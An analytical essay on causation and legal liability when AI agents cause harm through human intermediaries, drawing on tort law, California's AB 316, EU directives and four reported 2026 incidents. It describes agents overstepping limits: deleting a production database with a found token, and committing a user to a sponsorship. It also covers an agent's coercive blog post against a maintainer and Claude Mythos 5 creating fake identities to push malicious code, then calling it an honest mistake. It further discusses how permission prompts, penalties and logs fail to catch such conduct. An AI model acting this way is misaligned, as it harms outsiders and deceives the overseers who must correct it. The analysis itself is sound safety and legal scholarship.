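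Suppose 80% of technicians would comply with Monday's email as written, but only 10% would if it also said that the disks held a clinic's only records. If the AI agent knew this about the disks and left it out, the gap is 0.7. The shutdown then depended heavily on what the technician was not told, so it is reasonable to include the shutdown in a description of what the AI agent did. If the gap is close to 0, withheld information does not explain the technician's decision.

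The facts in k have to bear on the harm because people may also care about facts that don't. Rogers would not have taken the job if he had known it was a publicity stunt, but the flowers were harmless either way. This requirement follows du Bois-Pedain's point about hidden motives that do not add to the danger.

The test distinguishes between two technicians whom Hart and Honoré's rule treats alike. If the AI agent knew that the disks were in use but told the technician they were empty, the gap is large. The hurried technician didn't read the agent's warning. Adding the same facts to the message would change nothing, so the gap is 0, which seems fairer than the rule to an agent that gave the warning.

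But the test cannot replace the rule, because it measures only the difference between what the AI agent knew and what it passed on. If an outdated inventory misled both the agent and the technician, that difference is zero, even though the technician was badly informed. It is also zero when an approver overlooks a defect that the coding agent had not noticed either. In such cases the person's choice was uninformed, although nobody exploited their ignorance.

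Nor does the test detect pressure. A technician under a standing order might comply whatever the message said. Krook describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, a mentally ill man who told a chatbot in 2021 that he planned to kill the Queen. The chatbot called the plan "very wise", and the judge found that its encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. Chail already knew what he intended to do, so the information gap would have been about 0. To capture influence of this kind, one needs a second comparison:

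influence = P(act | m) − P(act | no message)

For Monday's email, influence is high if technicians rarely switch off the cooling without a request. High influence with a small information gap fits a willing technician, who knew what would happen and switched off the cooling because the AI agent asked. It also fits a technician under orders, so an investigator would still have to find out what consequences the technician would have faced for refusing.

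Estimating the two quantities requires four kinds of data:

- what the AI agent had in its context at the time of the call, including the files it had read and the results of earlier calls
- exactly what the person saw, and what they already knew
- what the person did, including any questions they asked first
- what similar people do when they receive no message, the original message, or the message with the missing facts added

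The last item is the hardest to get. Asking the technician afterwards is not enough, because once the disks have failed, anyone would be inclined to say they would have refused. A company could instead give the case to other technicians as an exercise and assign the versions at random. It would need about 40 technicians in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in compliance from 80% to 50%, and about 290 in each group for a fall from 80% to 70%. Even then, the result would only estimate how likely technicians in general are to comply, so it would not prove what this technician would have done.

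Existing experiments cover parts of this. Chanda and colleagues recorded each physician's answer before and after the advice, which is close to the comparison for influence. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants learned of a defect from the visible failures, as they would from k. But they could not move on until the checks passed, so their corrections do not show what the information alone would have achieved.

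There is almost no evidence on how freely hired people act, because the marketplace studies record what requesters advertised, not what workers knew or why they accepted. A marketplace could test whether knowing a task's purpose affects workers' decisions by showing it to a random half of those who open the task and comparing how many in each half accept. Requesters with the most to hide would lie about the purpose, so researchers would have to post harmless tasks of their own, some with a stated purpose that many workers would object to, and tell everyone the truth before any work began.

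## Where liability law draws the line

After an accident, a court has to decide who pays, even if nobody can establish what the technician would have done with better information. Suppose that on Friday a doctor gives penicillin to one of the clinic's patients, who is allergic to it and has a severe reaction. The lost records would have shown the allergy. The patient could sue the company that used the AI agent or the developer that built it, and the clinic could sue over the lost records.

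### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

In the United States, someone who sues for negligence must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, factual causation, proximate causation and an injury. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains that courts ask what the defendant could have foreseen when they decide duty, breach and proximate causation.

At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the defendant had to take care towards the plaintiff. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), a railway guard accidentally caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring Helen Palsgraf, a bystander some distance away. Judge Cardozo held for the majority that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that people owe a duty of care to everyone, and that a jury should consider foreseeability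 under proximate cause. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty stage, but most states keep it there.

At the breach stage, a jury asks whether the defendant was careful enough, given how likely and how serious the foreseeable harm was and what precautions were available. The exact injury need not have been foreseeable. Abungu repeats an example of two friends who drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

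Proximate cause limits how far liability extends. Courts ask whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". A claim can fail because the type of injury was unforeseeable, the chain of events was unexpected, or the victim was outside the area of foreseeable danger.

Lawyers also call this limit the scope of the risk. Defendants are liable only for the kinds of harm whose risk made their conduct careless. If the company was careless to let its AI agent order equipment changes without review, that was because someone might carry out a bad order, and the loss of the records is a harm of that kind. If the technician had instead slipped on the stairs on the way to the server room, the missing review would have been a cause of the fall, but the fall would have been outside the scope of the risk because work orders aren't reviewed to prevent falls.

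This test avoids two of the earlier disputes. The court does not need to know when the AI agent's action ended, because the company was careless in setting up the agent without a review step, which it did before Monday. The technician's free decision also does not automatically end the company's liability, since a review is meant to stop people from carrying out bad orders.

### How finely to describe the harm

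Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how one describes it, just as Anscombe's man could know that he was sawing a plank without knowing that it was Smith's. All of these descriptions fit the patient's injury:

- An order from the AI agent caused harm that a review would have prevented.
- An order to switch off cooling destroyed records on which someone's health depended.
- An outdated inventory led the AI agent to tell a contractor's technician that some disks were empty, the disks held a clinic's only allergy records, and a doctor prescribed penicillin the day after they failed.

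The company could easily have predicted something matching the first description, but nobody could have predicted the third. Plaintiffs therefore argue for broad descriptions and defendants for narrow ones.

Courts have sometimes accepted broad descriptions of strange accidents. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a collision sent a railway engine around a circular track and into a second crash, which injured a passenger. In a 1938 New York case, a taxi hit a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Abungu reports that the courts treated both injuries as foreseeable. In the taxi case, the causal chain included the later conduct of the people who moved the car.

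When an autonomous AI agent injures someone, Abungu wants judges to describe what happened in broad terms when deciding whether a duty existed. In states such as New York, judges examine the details of a case before recognising a duty, so they may dismiss a claim before it reaches a jury. In one of Abungu's examples, a hospital's AI agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that no reasonable developer would have anticipated the unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that caused the error. Under Abungu's rule, the judge would ask only whether the AI agent had caused a personal injury through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). The family would not have to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error.

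The jury would still examine breach and proximate cause in detail, so an unexpected chain of events could defeat the claim later. The proposal also covers only personal-injury claims against developers. It would help the patient sue the developer of the office AI agent, but would not help the clinic recover the value of its records. Gabriel Weil, whom Abungu discusses, favours a broad description at the proximate-cause stage, where it would give more help to a plaintiff whose injury happened in an unusual way.

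#### The defendants' case

Developers have good arguments for narrower descriptions. People can take precautions only against risks they know about, and a developer who knows merely that an AI agent may malfunction has little idea which safeguard to add. Once the patient is in hospital, anyone can find a description broad enough to make the injury look predictable, but courts are supposed to judge defendants by what they knew or should have known beforehand. It is hard to think of an injury by an AI agent that "misuse, malfunction or misalignment", for example, would leave out.

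The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating argue that a duty to prevent unforeseeable injuries is unreasonably burdensome. They also think it is unlikely to make anyone more careful, since nobody can prepare for what they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that the proposal keeps foreseeability at the later stages, and that a wider duty would give injured people access to a court and might encourage developers to build more transparent systems.

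The main argument for the proposal is that developers could have used simpler models, such as decision trees, but chose less predictable ones for their accuracy and efficiency. Abungu concludes that developers should not benefit from the unpredictability they created. This is convincing where a developer had a realistic alternative, such as keeping better records or giving the AI agent fewer powers. It is less convincing about the choice of model, because no decision tree could do the office AI agent's job. If the only predictable alternative was not to build the agent, the argument supports making developers pay for accidents whether or not they were careless, which goes beyond negligence.

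#### Matching the description to the precaution

A standard test for breach suggests a better way to choose the description. It comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which Abungu cites on precautions. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose reviewing every equipment order would cost the company $500 a year. A bad order could cause a $400,000 loss in 200 ways, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per year. One of these is an outdated inventory. If the court considers only that pathway, the expected loss is $4 a year, so omitting the review was reasonable. If it considers all 200, the expected loss is about $800 a year, so the omission was careless.

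The second calculation is the right one if a review would have caught a bad order whatever its origin. The description of the harm should then include every pathway that the missing precaution would have blocked and exclude those it would not have affected, which gives defendants some protection. A review of equipment orders would not have stopped the AI agent from leaking a password, so the risk of leaks is not evidence that omitting the review was careless. If reviewers missed half of the bad orders, as people who approve an AI agent's work might, the review would save only $400 a year and would no longer be worth its cost.

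### Whether the AI agent's conduct breaks the chain

Even if a harm was foreseeable, a court may ask whether something broke the causal chain between the defendant and the injury. In the cooling example, two things could have broken it. The AI agent's conduct comes between the company or developer and the email, and the technician's conduct comes between the email and the shutdown.

In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after booking. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the airline responded to Moffatt's small claim by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed its link to the correct policy. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website and awarded Moffatt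 $812.02 in damages and fees.

Under California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the final bill, connects the ban with the rule about intervening acts. It raises the concern that defendants would present an AI system's decision as an independent cause that broke the link between their own carelessness and the harm. In its example, a company skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars, and at an unmarked road closure the software makes a car accelerate and injure a pedestrian. Under the new law, the pedestrian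 can win by proving faults in the design or testing, regardless of the software's "decision" to accelerate.

The law does not make defendants liable for everything their AI systems do. It expressly allows them to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The legislature added the subsection allowing this after the trade association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that an earlier version might have prevented it. Plaintiffs must prove the same elements as before, although TechNet still warned of strict liability, which is liability without proof of fault.

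Under the added subsection, the developer of the office AI agent may not avoid liability by arguing that the agent thought of the shutdown by itself. The developer may still argue that nobody could have foreseen such a plan. Judges have to separate these two arguments, though the same log entries might support both. The subsection also makes the description of the harm more important, because foreseeability is the closest defence that remains.

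No defendant had won with the autonomy defence when California banned it, so the ban may change few results. Its main value is probably to prevent years of litigation over whether the defence is valid. The ban is also easy to justify under Hart and Honoré's rule, which gives special status to the free and informed choices of responsible people. The choices of an AI agent that is not legally responsible for anything are unlikely to qualify.

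### People who come after the AI agent

California's law allows the company to argue the second kind of break by presenting evidence of the technician's fault. A jury can then reduce the company's share of the damages. Courts are starting to decide whether a person who relies on an AI system's output should have checked it first.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable on 28 May 2026 for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), the summaries claimed, among other things, that a publisher lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and often changed its name to avoid being identified. The court issued an interim injunction with possible fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

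Google argued that users were responsible for checking the results themselves. Users could do some checking, because link symbols beside parts of the summary opened the relevant search results, according to the version of the judgment on Gesetze Bayern (2026), a Bavarian legal database. The court rejected Google's argument, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court treated the summaries differently from ordinary search results because they were in Google's own words, because they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and because the victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy.

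The result fits the rules on intervening acts. A reader who believes a false summary without clicking the links is careless at most, and carelessness does not usually break the chain of causation. The harm also falls on the publisher rather than the reader, since the publisher loses customers when readers fail to check and has no way to make them do so. But the ruling does not rest on causation alone, because the court's third reason, the need for a remedy, would apply even if readers were fully informed.

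The ruling has limited reach because it concerns what Google itself published, and an injunction against repeating a statement does not require a court to trace a financial loss through each reader's decision. The law firm SKW Schwarz compares it with another German decision that treats AI answers differently. Google announced that it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026), so a higher court may disagree.

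*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised a harder question, because the person who acted after the AI system was also the victim. Megan Garcia sued a chatbot company and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including those for negligence and product liability. Abungu cites the order as a sign that courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the son's own act broke the chain of causation, and the settlement sets no precedent on that point. His age and the chatbot's influence are reasons to doubt that his act was the kind of free and informed choice Hart and Honoré had in mind.

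### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, deals with later actors more directly. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, and a manufacturer is liable for damage caused by a defect even if it was not negligent. Under Article 13, a third party's act or omission that also contributed to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, but the victim's own fault can.

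If a defect in the AI agent led to Monday's email, the technician's carelessness would not reduce what the developer owed the patient, although the developer might recover some of the money from the technician's employer. The patient would still have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the injury, though legal presumptions could help in difficult cases. So the directive does not make the developer pay for a loss that someone else caused entirely independently.

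The clinic would be in a worse position than the patient, because only natural persons can claim under the directive and it does not cover the loss of data used for professional purposes. The directive would compensate the most remote victim in the chain but not the first, since the type of loss matters more than the number of steps leading to it.

The EU's AI Act uses an even broader causal test, but for reporting incidents rather than for compensation. Article 3 defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The patient's reaction could qualify even though a technician and a doctor both acted before it happened.

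The word "indirectly" has no obvious limit, which would be a serious fault in a rule about who pays. It is more sensible in a rule about reporting, because investigators need to hear about a case before they can decide whether someone's choice broke the chain of causation. The duty to report mainly covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which an office assistant usually is not. A separate duty covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

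### Finding the departure in the log

Knowing that a harm was foreseeable does not tell a court how to divide liability between a user and a developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to look for the point where the AI agent left the undertaking that the user had authorised. The main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, tool calls, approvals and results. A court would ask four questions about the step that did the harm:

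- Did a person set an overall objective?
- Do the tool calls or declared subgoals in the log lead from that objective to the step in question?
- Was the step within the AI agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or affecting other people?

Suppose the company told its AI agent to reduce electricity costs. According to its log, the agent searched for rarely used rooms, chose the server room and emailed the technician. The email was then a means to the company's objective, even if nobody had authorised it. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client sets the goal and the contractor chooses the methods. Clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods, so liability would tend to fall on whoever gave the AI agent wide powers without requiring confirmation.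 That could be the developer, or the company if it configured the agent.

The result changes if the company asked only for help with booking meetings and nothing in the log connects that objective to the cooling. Yao then applies the law of "frolic and detour". An employer is liable when an employee makes a small detour during work, but not when the employee abandons the work for a frolic of their own. By analogy, the user would escape liability for the AI agent's frolic, and the developer would face strict product liability for a design that allowed it.

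Yao also proposes a standard of care for developers. An AI agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, show its sources and uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A court could verify these features without judging how reasonable a model's output was.

The comparison with contractors is awkward because a company that gives detailed instructions controls the means, and so takes on more liability than one that says "cut costs" and ignores how it is done. Yao partly answers this by holding users responsible when they knowingly grant very broad authority. But the law protects clients partly because a human contractor can also be sued and can refuse a foolish job. An AI agent cannot be sued, and a user who delegates to it has not transferred the risk to anyone who agreed to bear it.

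The idea of a frolic also fits badly with California's new law, which covers both users and developers of AI systems. A user who says "my AI agent went off on a frolic of its own" comes close to claiming that the AI autonomously caused the harm. The user could still argue that the developer was at fault, but that would normally divide the liability rather than eliminate the user's share.

The log also has practical problems. Yao acknowledges that the developer or deployer most likely to face liability often controls it, and suggests that courts should draw adverse conclusions from missing or selective records. That remedy handles gaps better than misleading entries, because a declared subgoal is only text the model produced and may not explain what it did. Yao accepts that nobody has tested the framework against court decisions. Yao also concedes that users may get used to confirmation prompts,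 and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests that this is a real danger.

Finally, a harmful step can be one the AI agent was instructed to take. If a manager had told the agent to get the server room's cooling switched off, it would have followed instructions and the clinic would still have lost its records. Checking the log for departures from instructions helps to divide liability between the user and the developer, but it does not settle whether someone should have checked what was on the disks.

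### When hired people do not know the plan

Krook looks at the people an AI agent hires and asks who would be guilty of a crime, whereas Yao looks mainly at the link between the user and the agent. In one of Krook's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money", and it organises an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people to set up a company, arrange its finances and hold meetings. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the workers may not know what they are part of. When someone commits a crime through a person who does not know about it, called an "innocent agent", the law normally blames whoever gave the instructions. Here the instructions came from an AI agent, which is not a legal person.

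Krook analyses five scenarios and assesses the liability of four parties in each: the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired worker. Only one of the 20 outcomes is clear liability, for a user who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime. In ten, liability depends on matters such as knowledge or negligence, and in nine Krook finds none. These figures overstate the liability gap, because five of the nine concern the AI agent itself, which no court could convict in any scenario, and only four concern people or companies. A crime also goes unpunished only if every party in the same scenario avoids liability. The clearest example is the pyramid scheme, provided that none of the workers knew or suspected what was going on.

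Krook also relies on an outdated rule for users who intend one crime and get another. Citing a 1985 case, *Chan Wing-siu*, Krook treats these users as liable for the further crime if they foresaw it as a possible result of a joint plan. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that the law had taken a wrong turn in *Chan Wing-siu* and that foresight is only evidence that the person intended to assist or encourage the further crime. A user whose AI agent goes further than the user wanted is therefore harder to convict, so on this point the gap is wider than Krook suggests.

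To close the gap, Krook would make users and workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and make it an offence to deliberately bypass an AI system's safeguards. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks. Krook rejects punishing AI agents, partly because a user could start again in a new chat.

Strict liability for workers is the weakest part of this proposal. Judging by the marketplace listings, even careful workers often had no way to learn what a task was for. Existing law already covers workers who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking, since wilful ignorance can count as knowledge. A stricter rule would mainly catch people who had no reason to be suspicious. It makes more sense to put the burden on users, who choose the AI agent's objective and decide whether to let it hire anyone.

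Even where criminal law has a gap, people who lost money in the pyramid scheme could sue the user or developer for negligence. In California, neither could rely on the AI agent's autonomy as a defence. The developer would be more likely to lose that case than a criminal one because a civil court may accept a broad description of the foreseeable harm. Criminal courts have good reason to require more specific knowledge or intention before punishing someone.

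Both proposals can be applied together when the office AI agent, instead of emailing the technician, pays a stranger $50 to switch off the cooling. Answering Yao's questions would establish whether the company's instructions covered hiring people for such a job, and Krook's analysis would depend on what the stranger knew about the disks. The job posting is evidence for both, so the company should log its exact wording and every answer the agent gave when the stranger asked what the job was for.

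## The views compared on four incidents

In the cooling example, we know what each technician believed and what the AI agent had told them, but the records of real incidents have gaps. The four incidents below, all from 2026, also differ in how much people had to do between a tool call and its effect. In one, an AI agent deleted a company's data without any further human action. In the other three, the result depended respectively on a businessman who made a deal, the readers of a blog post, and a programmer who had to approve some code.

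### A storage volume deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April, its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an AI coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the live database that customers rely on and all the backups on the same storage volume. The agent did this with one call to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the deletion took nine seconds.

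The agent had been doing routine work in staging, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credentials problem. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, and looked for a token, a string of characters that gives software access to an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation and asked for no confirmation. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, Railway later reported that it had recovered the data and added a delay to deletions.

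The narrow and extended views put the end of the deletion at most nine seconds apart, too short a time for anyone to step in. The recovery of the data is a bigger problem for describing what happened, because "it destroyed the production data" seemed true that afternoon but turned out to be false. "It deleted the volume" was true throughout. Railway's new delay would separate the views further, because the company could cancel a deletion hours after the call, but it would cancel it in the same way on either view.

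The fine-grained view is more informative. With one call, the AI agent deleted a volume, a live database and that database's backups. It deleted the last two only because the volume contained them. If Cursor had asked for approval, the request would probably have shown the operation name, `volumeDelete`, and the volume's identifier. Someone who thought the volume belonged to staging could have read that carefully and still approved it. To be useful, the request would have had to show what was on the volume, which requires looking it up.

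An impact penalty could have failed for the same reason. Suppose that using the live database is one of three equally weighted auxiliary goals, with a value of 10 before the deletion and 0 after it. On the real facts, the penalty for the call is 10/3, or 3.33. But if the agent had estimated a 1% chance that the volume held live data, it would have calculated a penalty of only 0.033, which a reward of 1 for finishing the task would have outweighed. Crane published a written explanation in which the agent admitted guessing instead of checking, and a penalty calculated from that guess would not have corrected it.

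Nobody's choice came between the call and the deletion, so the causal link between them holds under Hart and Honoré's rule. The people who left the token in a file and those who designed Railway's tokens made their decisions before the call, like the contractor who issued the standing order.

Those decisions matter more to liability. PocketOS's customers would first seek compensation from PocketOS, which could then try to recover its losses from Railway or the companies behind the AI agent, subject to their contracts. A delay on deletions would have protected the data against a careless employee or a stolen token as well as an AI agent. A court that describes the harm to match the missing precaution should therefore ask how likely a mistaken deletion was from any of these causes. Railway's later change would not prove that it had been careless, since American courts generally refuse to treat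 a repair after an accident as proof of earlier negligence.

Accounts disagree about what PocketOS had authorised. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* blames the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to production, while other accounts say the agent found the token by itself. Both could be accurate if "access" means only that the token was in a file the agent could read. But leaving a token where an agent can find it does not give the agent permission to use it. In its explanation, the agent also mentioned explicit rules against destructive actions. If PocketOS had written such rules, the deletion was forbidden, though the agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence of why it broke them.

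### A sponsorship for a speaking slot

Another AI agent was trying to get its user a speaking slot at Davos, the Swiss resort where the World Economic Forum meets. It agreed with a businessman on a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. The effect was a commitment, which took only an email to produce.

On the narrow view, the AI agent's part ended with its last message about the deal. That message completed the deal if it accepted the businessman's offer, but if it made an offer, there was no deal until he accepted. On the extended view, the agent's action lasted at least until the deal was made, and possibly until someone paid. The user would care about the period between agreement and payment because they might still be able to withdraw, but both views recognise that period.

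The agent committed the user to pay by sending the email, a clear case of what Goldman calls conventional generation. Certain words from someone with authority count as a promise. Without that authority, the same message might have been only an attempt to make one. A permission system that checked tools would have checked whether the agent could send an email. A spending limit that counted only payments would not have helped, since the agent could promise 24,000 francs without moving any. The user needed a limit on commitments, and to enforce it, software would have to recognise a commitment in ordinary prose.

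An impact penalty has the same weakness. If its simulation tracks bank balances, the deal changes nothing on the day the email is sent. If it tracks what the user can still afford, the penalty could be large, but only if the user would honour the deal. A designer would have to decide whether the simulated user pays, refuses or negotiates. The reward might also outweigh the penalty, because a sponsorship may be the price of a speaking slot.

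The businessman agreed freely, but his agreement was what the AI agent sought, so it does not break the causal link under Hart and Honoré's rule. If he thought the user had approved the price when nobody had, the agent had withheld, or at least not supplied, a fact that bore directly on whether he would be paid. He would then be one of the people at risk, as well as someone whose conduct came between the agent's action and its consequences.

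Contract law would probably decide who bears the loss. A user who authorised the agent to buy a sponsorship would normally have to pay, and a user who gave the businessman good reason to believe the agent had that authority might have to pay too. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form contracts for the person who uses it, but a deal made for Davos could fall under Swiss law. A court would need to know whether the user had set a budget and whether the businessman knew he was negotiating with software. The sum and the parties alone do not establish either fact, and neither depends on when the agent's action ended.

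### A post attacking a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February, as Willison (2026) describes, an AI agent's account submitted a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code, offering a small performance improvement. Shambaugh closed the request. The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice. Anthropic describes the post as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision.

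The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents with little supervision. Its operator later came forward anonymously. According to Longterm Wiki, the operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an AI agent could contribute to open-source scientific software, and ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator did not explain why.

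This incident is the hardest for the extended view. If the action was harming Shambaugh's reputation, and it lasts until its effects occur, it continues for as long as new readers believe the post. It could pause for a month and resume when someone finds the page through a search. On the narrow view, the action ended at a definite time, when the post was published, and the damage that accumulates afterward is a consequence.

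The narrow view also separates the operator's six days from the agent's action. The agent had finished publishing, and the operator then failed to do something, such as stopping the agent or taking the post down. How serious that failure was depends on when the operator read the post, and the operator's silence doesn't make that clear. On the extended view, those days look like part of one long attack, in which the agent and its operator are hard to tell apart.

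The post harmed Shambaugh's reputation through its other readers, but it could put pressure on him even if he alone read it. On the fine-grained view, trying to coerce him and damaging his reputation are therefore on separate branches of the act tree, and the attempt was complete whether or not anyone else saw the post. A request for permission to publish the post would have covered both acts, but to recognize them the approver would have had to read the text and know that Shambaugh had just rejected the agent's code.

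Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the reaction of readers who believed an unfair accusation does not break the link to the agent, because those readers were uninformed. The news site Ars Technica later covered the story and attributed to Shambaugh sentences he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the journalists had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had made some up because his site blocks AI systems. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The journalists seem to have been careless rather than malicious, so the rule would also connect the false quotations to the first agent's post, which is a stranger result.

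The scope-of-the-risk view gives a better answer. Publishing an attack is dangerous because people may believe or repeat it. A news site inventing quotations and attributing them to the victim is a different kind of harm, even though it would not have happened without the post. The journalists and their editors are responsible for the false quotations.

A penalty that counted every difference from a world without the post would include the false quotations. It would also include articles that took Shambaugh's side, because attainable utility preservation counts changes in either direction. A simulation that stopped at publication would count almost nothing. To get a sensible figure, the designer would have to list Shambaugh's reputation among the things that matter before the agent encountered him.

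A path-specific objective might do better, but only if its designers choose carefully what to protect. If the agent gained nothing through Shambaugh's decision about the code, it would have no reason to attack him, but it would also have no reason to submit good code, which succeeds only if a maintainer accepts it. The delicate part would have to be narrower, such as his fear of public criticism, so that the agent could still gain by persuading him that the change was useful.

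Liability would probably fall on the operator first, if Shambaugh could identify them. A defamation claim needs a false statement of fact, and a court might treat an accusation of prejudice as opinion. In California, the operator could not argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously. The companies that supplied the models would be harder to hold liable because each saw only part of the agent's work. An anonymous operator's description of their own instructions is weak evidence of what they authorised. The stated purpose covers submitting code to open-source projects, but does not obviously cover writing about the people who reject the code.

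### Malicious code and invented reviewers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered the fourth incident in its own systems on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes setting AI agents a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions.

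In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to press one maintainer to approve the change. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The agent called the problem an honest mistake, appeared to correct it, and then tried to add malicious code again. Constantin reports in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026) that the agent told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair." Nobody approved the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

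#### When an attack ends without its effect

On the extended view, there is no successful attack to assign a date to, because the effect that would have completed it never occurred. Mythos 5 did attempt to insert the code, and an attempt consists of what the agent did to bring the effect about. The extended and narrow views therefore agree that the agent's conduct ended when its run did. But the run included many calls, and a log that recorded only those calls would be accurate yet make the campaign hard to see, since creating an account and answering a comment are both ordinary actions. The log also needs to give the calls a shared label for the project they served.

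In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) drew their own boundary for a larger test they built for AISI. They placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios and divided an attack on an outsider into five stages. Investigating the target and developing an attack had no effect beyond the limits of the task. Creating a fake identity was the earliest stage that had one. The last stage was attempting to deliver malicious code, whether or not anyone accepted it. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the other six models.

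This scoring follows the narrow view, which is sensible because counting only successful attacks would have given an agent a better score whenever the simulated maintainer was more alert. When Mythos 5 stopped short, it mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason, while several newer models mostly reasoned that an attack was harmful or outside the task. An unfinished attack can therefore be a sign of caution or of a sign-up form that was hard to get past.

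#### What the maintainer knew

If the maintainer had approved the code because the invented reviewers vouched for it, that decision would not have broken the causal link. The maintainer would have chosen freely but would have been badly informed because of the agent. The information gap would have been close to its maximum, since almost no maintainer would knowingly accept malicious code. The outside developer's warning revealed some of what the agent was hiding. If a maintainer had then approved the code in order to harm the project's users, the maintainer's own choice would have been a better candidate for the cause.

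Some effects passed through other AI agents instead. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Under the free-choice rule, the later agents' decisions don't relieve anyone of responsibility, because those agents were not responsible people. An investigator would trace the reuse back to whoever ran the agents without keeping their runs separate.

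#### What the replays show about permission

AISI had given the agents open internet access to download tools. Nobody had to approve individual uses, so no permission request would have appeared before the agent contacted the maintainer. AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into giving access or information). It had also misconfigured some of the tasks, so an agent might wrongly conclude that only a forbidden route would work. This doesn't fully explain the behavior, since in some runs an agent acted the same way with all the instructions it needed.

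A clearer instruction might not have prevented the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues restarted Mythos 5 from just before it submitted the malicious change, with a simulator in place of the internet. A model on a long task works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider and that the internet was real. After about four additions, when asked directly, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of scope. It still went on attacking in every sample they observed, even with all 16 pieces of evidence.

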